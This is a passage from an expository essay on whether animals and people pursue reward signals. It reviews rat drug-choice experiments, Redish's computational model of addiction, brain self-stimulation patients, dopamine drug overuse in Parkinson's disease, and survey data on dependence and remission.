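| Both rewards cost 8 presses instead of 2 | 10 | Stronger |
| Sweet water delayed by up to 18 seconds | 11 | Slightly weaker |
| Six hours of cocaine a day for 18 days beforehand | 11 | No rat came to prefer cocaine |
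| An hour of cocaine just before choosing | 10 | Still strong |

The rats with long access to the drug had more than tripled their daily intake, which researchers regard as a mark of addiction, but they still switched to sweet water when they could get it.

*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, a later paper from the same laboratory, found the same preference in 24 of 29 rats. But when the rats worked for one reward at a time and the number of presses required kept rising, they gave up later for cocaine than for saccharin. A ranking based on effort would have put cocaine first. Cocaine makes rats more active, which might have increased their pressing, but the reversal is still a reason not to assume that an animal has a single ranking of rewards that every test will reveal.

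Vandaele and colleagues found in 2016 that rats under the influence of cocaine chose it over sweet water more often, apparently because the drug reduced their appetite for the sweet taste. This seems compatible with the last row of the table, because a 0.25 mg dose lasts only about four minutes, so most of its effect would have worn off between choices ten minutes apart. Aigner and Balster's monkeys, which took cocaine around the clock, may never have been free of the drug for long enough to want much food.

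The choice also depends on the species and the drug. In one experiment that Lenoir and colleagues discuss, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet. Most rats prefer saccharin to heroin at first, but *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* reports that long access to heroin made more of them choose it, even after they had recovered from acute withdrawal. Long access to cocaine had no such effect.

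### Another rat or a drug

Marco Venniro and his colleagues at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) gave rats a choice between two levers, one that delivered a drug and one that opened a door to another rat. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) reports that the rats chose the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. The original paper, *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), reports that this preference held across drugs, doses and both sexes. It also held for rats that already lived with others, so it wasn't simply due to isolation.

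Rats evidently valued social contact highly, but they chose the drug more often if the contact was delayed or if choosing it brought a shock. NIDA (2018) adds that rats with signs of addiction were likely to go back to the drug only when the delay was long enough or the punishment strong enough.

Choosing company also affected later drug seeking. Rats that experimenters had cut off from methamphetamine pressed for it more after 15 days than after one, roughly 35 to 38 times in half an hour compared with 15 to 25. Rats that had given it up for company pressed about 20 times in both tests.

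Alcohol is an exception. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* found that rats almost always chose alcohol over time with another rat. This held whether the other rat was a cagemate or a stranger, and whether the rats lived alone or in a group. Rats drink alcohol, which has a taste and calories, while the other drugs were injected into a vein. The rats may therefore have chosen alcohol partly as a food, so their choice is hard to attribute to a larger reward signal.

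### Rats that don't stop

Averages hide large differences between rats. In 2004, Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza adapted the psychiatric criteria for addiction to rats that had taken cocaine for about three months. They looked for rats that kept trying to get cocaine when a signal showed that none was available, worked unusually hard for a dose, and went on taking it when it came with a foot shock. Only a minority did all three. Venniro's experiments used the same kind of score. Even high-scoring rats chose company over the drug, and their scores did not predict how much delay or punishment it took to weaken that choice.

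Long exposure can make drug seeking harder to deter. Vanderschuren and Everitt reported in 2004 that a sound rats associated with shock suppressed cocaine seeking after limited experience with cocaine, but not after prolonged experience. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, rats that worked for sugar cut back much more under foot shocks than rats that worked for cocaine.

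Persisting despite shocks, as some rats did for heroin and some mice did for light stimulation, may not show that an animal wants the reward more. *Role of serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus in heroin self-administration* reports that when heroin came with a mild shock, some rats cut back and others didn't, yet the two groups seemed equally sensitive to both heroin and pain. The persistent rats may have failed to learn that their own pressing caused the shock, or failed to act on it. That would be a fault in control, which a rat could have without placing an unusually high value on heroin.

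### An error that learning cannot cancel

Redish's *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, from 2004, proposes a way in which a drug could become more and more valuable to an ordinary learner. Unlike food, a drug that raises dopamine directly might keep producing a prediction error however well the learner predicts it. In the notation used for the juice example, with D for the drug's own contribution, the error becomes

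δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

The second D keeps δ from falling below D, so every dose raises the drug's value. Without it, the drug would act like a slightly larger reward, and its value would settle at r + D.

Suppose food and a drug each give a reward of r = 1, and the drug also adds D = 0.2. The discount factor γ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. A cue comes before each one, and nothing follows either.

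| Trial | Error for food | Value of food cue after | Error for drug | Value of drug cue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 100.75 |

On the fourth trial, the first expression in the formula gives 1 − 1.05 + 0.2 = 0.15, so the floor applies. From then on, the drug cue gains 0.1 per dose. Redish used a much smaller D of 0.025 in one of his simulations. At this learning rate, it would then take 80 doses to add 1 to the value, which fits the idea that casual use gradually turns into compulsion. The learner still follows its value estimates, but the drug inflates them.

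Redish thought it highly unlikely that value really rises without limit, because the brain adapts to drugs. He ran a version of his model in which dopamine loses 1% of its effect with each dose. In the example above, the value would then level off at about 10.7.

The model fits the finding by Phillips and colleagues that, in trained rats, both the cue and the cocaine raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. A fully expected natural reward should produce little response of its own. The choice experiments fit the model less well. It allows rats to prefer a large enough alternative to a drug, but the alternative should have to be larger after every dose. Some of the rats in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* took nearly 1,300 doses over six months, and when neither reward was available afterwards, they still pressed more on the saccharin lever. The model also implies that requiring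 more work for each reward should reduce rats' preference for cocaine less than their preference for sweet water. When Lenoir and colleagues required more lever presses for both, the rats shifted toward the sweet water.

Redish suggested a more direct test using blocking, the procedure in which Steinberg and colleagues added dopamine bursts to expected sugar water. He predicted that if a tone already signals cocaine and a light then comes on with it, a rat should still learn about the light, because the prediction error never reaches zero. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler ran this test in 2007 and found that the tone did block learning about the light. Jaffe and colleagues reported in 2014 that blocking was absent in rats that responded most strongly for nicotine, so the prediction may hold for some drugs or some animals.

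The cocaine result is evidence against a large D but not necessarily against a small one. With D at 0.025, the first pairing of a new light with cocaine would produce an error of 1.025 if nothing else predicted the drug, and about 0.025 if the tone already did. Animals trained with the tone would then learn about the light roughly forty times more slowly, which over a few days of training would look much like not learning at all.

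### Is sweet water just faster?

A rat starts drinking within two seconds of pressing the lever, while Lenoir and colleagues timed the first visible reaction to cocaine at about six seconds. Animals care less about rewards that come later, so a rat might choose the drink even if it would prefer cocaine without the delay.

The delay test is some evidence against this explanation, because the rats kept choosing the sweet water even when it came at 18 seconds, 12 seconds after the cocaine. Suppose cocaine is worth twice as much as the water, and the two are equally attractive only because cocaine arrives at six seconds and the water at two. The value of a reward must then halve every four seconds. Aligning the water's 12-second lag with that rate reduces its value by a factor of eight, so cocaine should be worth 16 times as much. Under hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls more slowly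 as the delay grows and which usually fits animal choices better, the ratio would still be 5 to 1.

The calculation assumes that cocaine's rewarding effect begins at the first visible reaction. Lenoir and colleagues cite evidence that the drug's chemical effects in the brain peak between 4 and 20 seconds after an injection begins. If the reward depends on that peak, an 18-second delay may have only made the two rewards equally slow. Speed alone would then be less likely to explain the preference for water, but the test would provide little evidence about a larger difference in timing.

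Later work has strengthened the objection. In 2021, Canchy and colleagues, from the same laboratory, argued that intravenous cocaine raises dopamine more slowly than previously assumed, and found that rats shifted towards cocaine when longer delays reduced the sweet water's head start. On their account, the original preference for sweet water is compatible with cocaine being rewarding because it releases dopamine. Delay also weakened the preference for company in Venniro's experiments, where the opening of the door to a companion was presumably a quick reward too.

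Monkeys may be less sensitive than rats to delays in receiving cocaine. In *Shallow discounting of delayed cocaine by male rhesus monkeys*, three monkeys chose between immediate food and delayed cocaine, and cocaine lost value with delay more slowly than food had in an earlier experiment. If the same were true of rats, a delay of a few seconds would reduce cocaine's value only slightly, but a study of three monkeys is weak evidence.

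### Does the larger signal win?

The rats chose the sweet option over cocaine, at least when both were available immediately. Yet when Lenoir and colleagues compared 18 earlier papers, they found that cocaine raised dopamine in the lower part of the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, far more than sugar or saccharin did. So the size of the dopamine rise doesn't by itself determine what a rat chooses.

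A better measure of the reward signal might still predict the animals' choices. Cells may respond less to dopamine when there is too much of it, so sweet water could affect them more than cocaine does, even though it releases less dopamine. Sweet tastes might also act through the brain's own opioids. The stress cocaine causes might reduce its overall signal, although rats with long experience of cocaine no longer hesitated at the cocaine lever and still preferred the water. But a signal that includes all of these factors and a discount for delay can fit almost any choice. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure the combined signal without using the animal's choices, and then see whether it predicts them.

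As in the choice between food and brain stimulation, both options set off the reward signal. Saccharin sets it off without providing energy, so a rat that prefers it to cocaine hasn't chosen nourishment over reward. Contact with another rat sets it off too. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that rats will work to activate the neurons that contact with young rats had activated. A rat that opens the door instead of taking heroin may want the other rat or the neural activity that the other rat's presence causes.

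## Brain stimulation and dopamine drugs in patients

Unlike a rat that opens a door to a companion, people can say what they wanted. They don't always know why they do things, so their explanations may be wrong. Doctors have given a few patients direct control of an electrode in their own brain, and many more people take drugs for Parkinson's disease that replace or imitate dopamine.

### Heath's patients in New Orleans

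Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in patients hospitalized with depression, schizophrenia and other psychiatric illnesses. Many of the electrodes were in what he called the septal region. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, this region was much larger than the septal nuclei and included part of the ventral striatum, where dopamine neurons release much of their dopamine. In 1964 Heath reported that stimulating this region had sexually aroused 54 patients to varying degrees but had never produced an orgasm.

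His group had already let some patients stimulate themselves. One experiment, published in *Science* in 1963, involved a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. According to *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, the researchers labelled each electrode "rewarding" or "aversive" and gave the man a lever and a button. They varied which electrode each control operated, much as experimenters had done with rats and monkeys.

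*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, also from 1963, describes two patients and what they said about the stimulation. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. This is a warning about the animal experiments, which often measured only the rate of pressing. By that measure alone, these patients could easily have seemed to be enjoying themselves.

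Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man he called B-19. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reports that he had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression and also had temporal lobe epilepsy. His electrodes were in the septal region and the nucleus accumbens. According to *robert heath*, an unsigned web page, he stimulated himself some 1,500 times in one three-hour session. That is about half the hourly rate of Olds's rat with a septal electrode. The page quotes a paper by Moan and Heath, which describes "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation" and says they had to disconnect him despite his vigorous protests.

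Heath was also trying to make B-19, who was gay, attracted to women. proto.life's *the shocking thing about the brain* (2018) describes how Heath stimulated B-19's brain while B-19 watched pornography and spent time with a prostitute. American psychiatrists then listed homosexuality as a "sexual deviation", as Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* notes. Heath also tested the drugs LSD and bulbocapnine on Black prisoners without their knowledge, allegedly for a CIA mind-control programme, though Mind Hacks found no reliable source for the claim that the CIA funded him.

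Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, found that published accounts of the work were mostly admiring for almost twenty years and that sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. In History News Network's *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster a Victim of Presentism?*, Heath's biographer, Lone Frank, says he is being unfairly judged by present-day standards. Even if she is right, his reports are poor evidence about what his patients felt. A suicidal man in hospital who depends on his doctor is poorly placed to refuse an experiment or to say that it did nothing for him. Heath also had a reason to describe the stimulation as pleasurable, because he was relying on the pleasure to change the man's desires. The man's button presses and protests are therefore better evidence than Heath's descriptions of his feelings.

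### The woman with a dial at home

A later patient had far more freedom to use her electrode. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. The electrode was in the right thalamus, in a nucleus that relays sensations from the body. Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations.

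She found that they were strongest when she left the stimulator running at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. The finger she used to turn the dial developed a chronic ulcer, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She carried on despite several episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. In the laboratory, stimulation weakened the left side of her body, impaired her verbal abilities and raised her level of the stress hormone cortisol.

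According to passages from the paper quoted by Mind Hacks, she at times begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. In her last two years of compulsive use, she had frequent anxiety attacks and was almost completely inactive. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

She clearly began to want the stimulation only after she had experienced it. She had agreed to an electrode for pain and discovered its other effect by accident, like the greedy learner that presses the untried button once. She later asked to have the stimulator taken away, much as the planner fences off the button, but she asked too late and couldn't stick to her requests.

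She also knew exactly where the sensations came from. On de Font-Reaulx's account, that knowledge should have weakened her desire for them, but it evidently didn't weaken it enough. An evidentialist could reply that her requests for help came from reflection, and that the stimulation strengthened her desire faster than reflection could weaken it, as a drug does in addiction. But then her case can't confirm the theory.

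It is also unclear whether she was pursuing a reward signal. The electrode was in a sensory relay and produced a recognisable bodily sensation, which may have set off her reward signal in the usual way. If so, like the rats whose electrodes may have imitated eating, she might have wanted the sensation and not the signal it triggered.

### Pleasure or urge

Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach doubt that electrodes of this kind gave much pleasure. In *Affective Neuroscience Of Pleasure* (2008), they point out that Heath never quotes B-19 as saying that the stimulation felt good. It made him want sex more, rather than serving as a substitute for it, and made him want to press the button more. They suggest that the current produced "wanting" without "liking", directed at whatever the patient noticed at that moment, above all the button and the act of pressing it. A person in that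 state could keep pressing without feeling or even expecting pleasure. The world might also suddenly seem more attractive, which the patient or an observing doctor could mistake for pleasure.

Several details of the 1986 case fit this reading. When researchers stimulated the woman in the clinic, she described erotic sensations mixed with anxiety, extreme thirst, and feelings of heat and cold. Like Heath's patients, she became aroused but had no orgasm. She also asked for the stimulator to be taken away, which she presumably would have had less reason to do if she had enjoyed the current as much as her behaviour suggested.

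Other details don't fit so well. Berridge and Kringelbach find no evidence of distinct pleasure in the report, but Portenoy and colleagues call the woman's erotic sensation a "pleasurable response". Heath wrote that B-19 felt pleasure, alertness and warmth, and his paper with Moan goes further. These are the doctors' words, and Heath's are suspect for the reasons already given. But the lack of a quotation from B-19 is weak evidence that he felt no pleasure, since doctors often summarise what patients tell them.

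Some electrodes do produce pleasure, a possibility that Berridge and Kringelbach leave open. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* describes a 23-year-old woman whose seizures began with feelings of bliss. Stimulation of her insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, gave her a "very pleasant funny sensation of floating". *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* reports that two people felt euphoria when researchers stimulated the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. One of them laughed and said he "could do this all day". In the same session, with other settings, he saw a green landscape and said repeatedly how badly he wanted to be there. He expressed a liking for the stimulation, but the longing he expressed was for the imagined landscape.

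Relief is another reason to press the button. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reviews surgeons' attempts to treat severe pain by stimulating the septal region. In one group, 12 of 19 patients had partial relief, and stronger current also brought a feeling of well-being and relaxation. Another surgeon's six patients tolerated the stimulation well, but only one got satisfactory relief. A third surgeon reported flushing and nausea in patients. A patient in pain or deep depression might press a button thousands of times because it briefly eased their suffering, and neither "pleasure" nor "urge" describes that motive very well.

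### Requests for more, and for less

By 2017, more than 130,000 people had received deep brain stimulation, most of them for movement disorders (Christen and Müller, 2017, *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation*). A generator under the skin sends a continuous train of pulses to an electrode in the brain. A doctor usually sets the strength, though some patients can adjust it themselves.

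A few of these patients have come to like the effect for its own sake. Mind Hacks mentions a case published in 2005, in which a man with Parkinson's disease discovered that switching his stimulator off and on gave him a "morphine like" sensation and grew fond of it. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports on a patient, recorded on video, whose mood rose during stimulation of the same structure, the subthalamic nucleus.

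*Deep Brain Stimulation Improves the Symptoms and Sensory Signs* describes a woman with chronic pain from a spinal injury who used her control quite differently from the woman in the 1986 case. At home, she could choose among several settings without knowing what they were, and she preferred a very low rate of 0.67 pulses a second. A change of setting took several days to alter her pain, so no choice had an immediate effect that could reinforce it. The 1986 patient felt the effect of the dial soon after she turned it. This difference in timing could explain much of the contrast in their behaviour, though their electrodes were also in different places.

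The patients most relevant to the question of reward have electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, close to where B-19 had his. Schlaepfer and colleagues stimulated this area in people with severe depression and reported in 2008 that, unlike Heath, they saw no "liking" effects. The patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. One man noticed no change but remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral, which he visited the day after the operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed 12 years earlier. Neither patient asked for more current.

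This result is close to the opposite of wireheading. Stimulating a central part of the reward system seems to have made things in the world more attractive to patients, but not the stimulation itself. However, the patients had no button to trigger the stimulation, and because they couldn't feel the current, they had little to ask for. A rat given the same stimulation regardless of what it did might also have shown more interest in its surroundings than in the electrode.

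Stimulation can also have harmful effects. Herzog and colleagues reported in 2003 that a woman with a subthalamic electrode acted as if she were in love with two neurologists and went on clothes-buying binges. As the stimulation continued, she became tense and hostile and believed that her sons were plotting to take her money.

Doctors who adjust stimulators for obsessive-compulsive disorder sometimes treat a smile or a burst of mirth as a sign of a good setting. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* notes that nobody knows whether these reactions predict a better outcome, and that about two-thirds of electrode contacts produce no noticeable reaction of this kind. A patient who asked for the setting that made them happier might therefore want better treatment, the feeling, or both, and the doctor couldn't tell which from the request alone.

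### Dopamine drugs in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons and makes movement slow and stiff. Patients take levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or *dopamine agonists*, which act directly on the cells that dopamine normally reaches. The drugs are meant to restore movement, but they also act on reward circuits. Patients usually keep their tablets at home, so they can take more than their doctor prescribed.

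Some patients with Parkinson's disease take more of their dopamine medication than they need to control their movement, a condition doctors call *dopamine dysregulation syndrome*. The criteria in *Impact of Impulse Control Disorders on Sleep-Wake Regulation in Parkinson's Disease* also include hoarding the drug and refusing to cut down even when it causes severe involuntary movements. *The Identification and Challenges of Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome* (Sulaiman and Leppla, 2025) describes a 48-year-old man who was taking up to 20 doses of levodopa a day, more than 5 grams in total. He had a history of opioid addiction, and his doctors had only presumed that he had Parkinson's disease.

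Other patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. Gatto and Aldinio (2019) write in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* that these behaviours share a failure to resist an impulse that ends up harming the patient or others. A 2021 European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, covered both kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share of patients |
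|---|---|
| Binge eating | 23.2% |
| Compulsive shopping | 15.1% |
| Excessive pursuit of hobbies | 14.7% |
| Hypersexuality | 11.7% |
| Compulsive use of Parkinson's medication | 9.4% |
| Compulsive gambling | 4.2% |
| At least one of these | About 45% |

About a fifth of the affected patients (9.4 out of 45) overused their medication, and the rest had only other compulsions. Overuse was still more than twice as common as gambling. Patients taking dopamine agonists reported every behaviour more often than patients who had never taken them. That comparison is better evidence about the drugs than the totals are, because people without Parkinson's disease also binge and overspend.

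The totals depend heavily on how researchers define and look for the behaviour. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found compulsive behaviours in 9 of 217 patients in Shanghai, or about 4%, after a specialist interviewed the possible cases. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, a Brazilian study from 2026, used a screening questionnaire and found symptoms in 42 of 90 patients, or 47%. Estimates for overuse of dopamine drugs also vary. *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* reports 15 of 364 patients in a British study and 7 of 202 in an Italian one, both around 4%, while *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, a review from 2026, gives a range of 2.2 to 10.4%.

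Even patients who overuse dopamine drugs may not be seeking a stronger reward signal. *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* reports that patients often say they take extra doses to escape the anxiety, low mood and fear that come when the drug wears off. This explanation is convenient for someone who wants more of a drug, but it is plausible because withdrawal can cause these feelings.

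### Why the tablet is seldom the target

If these drugs boost something like a reward signal, timing may be one reason most affected patients turn to shopping and gambling instead of taking more tablets. A reward signal can strengthen an earlier action only within a few seconds, and a tablet takes far longer than that to work. By the time the drug takes effect, the patient may be at a slot machine, and the drug can change what the patient learns there.

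Suppose a bet wins 1 with a probability of 0.4 and loses 1 with a probability of 0.6. An ordinary value learner's estimate settles at the average, −0.2, and it stops betting. An agonist acts on the receiving cells however the dopamine neurons fire, so it could hide part of the dip that follows a loss. If it halves every negative error, the estimate V settles where upward and downward changes balance:

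0.4(1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.6(1 + V)

This gives V ≈ 0.14, so the bet now seems worth making, although it still loses money on average. The learner therefore gambles even though it places no value on the drug.

This fits gambling better than binge eating, which involves no obvious series of losses. Berridge and Kringelbach's account explains both more easily, because a drug that increases "wanting" would make food, shops and slot machines all more attractive. On either account, the choice of drug should matter. Patients who overuse their medication typically take fast-acting forms, such as levodopa that dissolves in water or injected apomorphine. Faster-acting drugs are more likely to reinforce the act of taking them.

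A patient who understands the medication could also reason that taking more would make them feel more drawn to life, and deliberately do so. The survey suggests that most don't. This is some evidence that people can have access to a stronger reward signal and know roughly how to get it, yet still spend their effort on things in the world. But the involuntary movements are a strong deterrent, doctors control the supply, and many patients may never have noticed an effect they would want to repeat.

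### Who gets into a case report

More than 130,000 people have been treated, so we can't estimate how often patients become attached to their stimulators from a handful of published cases. Doctors write up cases like the woman who got an ulcer on her finger from turning a dial, but not patients who leave the dial alone. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to ask everyone in a large series about compulsive use. This would be feasible because pain surgeons still use the area where the 1986 patient had her electrode. *Centromedian–Parafascicular and Somatosensory Thalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, for example, describes 33 patients with permanent stimulators and an average follow-up of more than five years.

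Patients who overuse dopamine drugs are often too embarrassed to mention it, which makes the problem look rarer than it is. But most counts come from specialist clinics, which see the more difficult patients, and this may inflate the numbers.

The patients' illnesses also make it hard to apply this evidence to healthy people. Everyone with an electrode had a serious condition, and the current may have relieved pain, depression or fear that a healthy person wouldn't have had. Parkinson's disease has already damaged the dopamine system before patients take their first tablet. These patients' behaviour shows what direct stimulation can do to some people, but a healthy volunteer given the same dial might use it more, or not at all.

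## Drug use, abstinence and recovery in human populations

Surveys of drug users give a rough idea of how often people become attached to a strong artificial reward. Nicotine, cocaine and heroin all raise dopamine, and much of the population has tried at least one of them.

### How many users become dependent

Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994), in *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, used interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. They classed a person as dependent on a drug if that person had shown at least three of nine signs, such as withdrawal symptoms, failed attempts to cut down, and continued use despite knowing the harm. They defined a user as anyone who had taken the drug at least once for a non-medical reason.

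*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) used a later national survey to estimate how many users would become dependent at some point in their lives.

| Drug | Had ever used it (1994) | Users who had become dependent (1994) | Users expected to become dependent in their lifetime (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 75.6% | 31.9% | 67.5% |
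| Alcohol | 91.5% | 15.4% | 22.7% |
| Cannabis | 46.3% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Cocaine | 16.2% | 16.7% | 20.9% |
| Heroin | 1.5% | 23.1% | not estimated |

The heroin figure is based on few users, and its margin of error runs from about 12 to 34%. The two tobacco figures differ partly because smokers can take decades to become dependent, and the 1994 survey stopped at age 54. The later study also seems to have left out many people who had only tried a cigarette, since it counted 55 nicotine users for every 100 drinkers, compared with 83 in the earlier survey.

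About five in six people who had tried cocaine had never become dependent on it. The greedy learner in the chamber pressed the button on every trial after a single accidental press, but most people who try cocaine don't respond that way. Some of them may have had a weak dose or no easy way to get another. About half of people who use cocaine every week are dependent, though weekly users are presumably the people who liked it most to begin with.

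The newest American figures come from a 2025 survey of people aged 12 or older. *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health*, from SAMHSA, the federal agency that runs the survey, reports that 69.8 million people (24%) had used an illicit drug in the past year. Most of them had used marijuana, and 4.2 million people (about 1.4% of the population) had used cocaine. Addiction Policy Forum's *2025 National Survey Shows Declines in Substance Use Disorders* reports that 44.6 million people (15.3%) had a substance use disorder, down from 16.8% in 2024. Of these, 25.7 million had an alcohol use disorder, 26 million had a disorder involving other drugs, and 7.1 million had both. "Disorder" is a broader diagnosis than "dependence", so the disorder figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

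### How dependence ends

The psychologist Gene Heyman worked out how many people recover from drug dependence by comparing the share of people in surveys who had ever been dependent with the share who were dependent in the past year. If 3% of people have ever been dependent on a drug and 0.6% still are, then 80% of the cases are in remission. In *Quitting Drugs* (2013), Heyman found remission rates of 76, 83 and 81% in three large American surveys from the 1990s and early 2000s. A survey from the early 1980s gave only 57%, but it counted people as in remission only if they had no symptoms, while the later ones allowed up to two.

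Remission in this sense does not require abstinence. A person in remission from cocaine dependence may still take cocaine occasionally, may be dependent on alcohol, and may relapse later.

In *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine* (2011), Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated that 99.2% of people who become dependent on cocaine eventually remit, along with 97.2% for cannabis, 90.6% for alcohol and 83.7% for nicotine. Half the cocaine cases had ended after about 5 years, and half the nicotine cases after about 26. Heyman fitted a simple curve to the same data:

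share in remission after Y years = A(1 − e^(−rY))

Here A is the share who will ever remit, and r determines how quickly they do. For cocaine, A is 0.98 and r is 0.17, which gives 80% in remission after 10 years and 95% after 20. The curve implies that about 16% of those still dependent remit each year, whether they have been dependent for two years or twelve.

This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Redish's model, in which every dose raises the drug's value, so people with the longest histories should be the least likely to stop. The version in which the brain adapts to the drug fits better, because the drug's value levels off. Alternatively, the value may keep rising while jobs, children and failing health give people more and more reason to quit. The estimates for long histories of cocaine use are noisy because so few people are still dependent by then.

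Doctors, by contrast, tend to see most of their patients relapse. Heyman argues that this is because addicts in treatment have more psychiatric disorders than other addicts, so studies that follow patients select for addictions that last. But the surveys rely on people to remember when their symptoms began and ended, and they exclude those who died. *Systematic review of prospective studies investigating remission* (2010) found very few studies that had followed drug-dependent people over time, and those studies defined remission differently.

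### Heroin users returning from Vietnam

The best-known evidence on remission comes from American soldiers. In 1971 the army began testing the urine of men about to leave Vietnam, and those who tested positive for heroin or other opiates had to stay until they were clean. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed a sample of the men after they came home. Almost half had tried an opiate in Vietnam, and about 20% said they had been addicted. Only about 5% of the addicted men became addicted again within a year of returning, and about 12% within three years.

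The men had felt the drug's full effect, many of them daily for months, so unfamiliarity with the reward can't explain why they stopped. They could also still get opiates after returning. Nearly half of those who had been addicted took one again at least once, and most of those who did were not addicted again.

But almost everything else in their lives had changed. Heroin in Vietnam was cheap and pure enough to smoke, while at home it was expensive and usually had to be injected. The men had left behind the war, the boredom, and the places and friends they associated with the drug, so the study can't show how many would have stopped if they had stayed. Some critics objected that the veterans had never really been addicted. Heyman replies that if recovery proves someone wasn't an addict, no evidence could ever show that addicts recover.

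### Paying people not to use drugs

In *contingency management*, a clinic pays patients for each urine test that shows no drug. The psychologist Stephen Higgins designed a widely used version for cocaine. The first clean test earned a voucher worth $2.50, and each consecutive clean test after that earned $1.25 more than the last, with a $10 bonus for every three in a row. A positive test reset the voucher to $2.50, but five clean tests in a row restored it to its earlier value. After 30 consecutive clean tests, the next one earned $40. A patient who tested clean three times a week for 12 weeks could earn $997.50 in total.

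Higgins and colleagues tested the scheme on 40 patients in 1994. All of them got the same counselling, and half also got vouchers. Patients' longest stretch without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6 weeks in the other group. In the voucher group, 75% finished the 24-week treatment, compared with 40% of the others.

In a meta-analysis of patients taking medication for opioid addiction, Bolívar and colleagues (2021) found that payments had reduced the use of cocaine and similar stimulants by 0.70 standard deviations at the end of treatment. With an effect of that size, the average paid patient does better than about three-quarters of unpaid patients. Much of the benefit disappears when the payments stop. Ginley and colleagues (2021) looked at tests up to a year after the last payment and found that the odds of abstinence were only 1.22 times as high as in the comparison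 groups. If 30% of unpaid patients were abstinent, about 34% of paid patients would be.

These trials rule out the idea that an addict's drug-taking is a reflex, like a knee jerk, that no consequence could prevent. It could still be compulsive in a weaker sense, if addicts can resist the urge for a good enough reason but find it much harder to resist than an ordinary desire. Children with Tourette syndrome also suppress their tics more successfully when someone pays them to, and hardly anyone concludes that they have tics by choice.

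A patient can abstain for a $2.50 voucher without valuing it more than cocaine. People who enrol in treatment usually already have reasons to stop, and the voucher adds an immediate one. Rats that gave up cocaine for sweet water had no prior reasons to stop, so the two results may have different causes even though the behaviour looks similar.

### Turning down a reward in advance

Some people expect heroin to be so rewarding that they refuse to try it. National surveys record which drugs people take, not why they refuse others, so nobody knows how common this reason is compared with fear of illness, fear of the police, or lack of interest. As in Byrnes's example of the untried drug, these people might also be protecting their total pleasure over a lifetime.

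People who have been addicted to a drug are a more informative case, because a nativist can't explain their refusal to take it by inexperience. Someone who asks a doctor for naltrexone after years on heroin knows the reward well and arranges to block it.

Disulfiram works differently, by stopping the body from clearing a toxic product of alcohol, so that a drink soon causes flushing, nausea and a pounding heart. Some people inherit a gene that has a similar effect, and they tend to drink less. Skinner and colleagues pooled the trials of disulfiram in 2014 and found that it helped when patients knew what they were taking, but not in blinded trials. This makes sense if patients on disulfiram drink less because they expect to get ill, since in a blinded trial the patients on placebo fear the reaction too.

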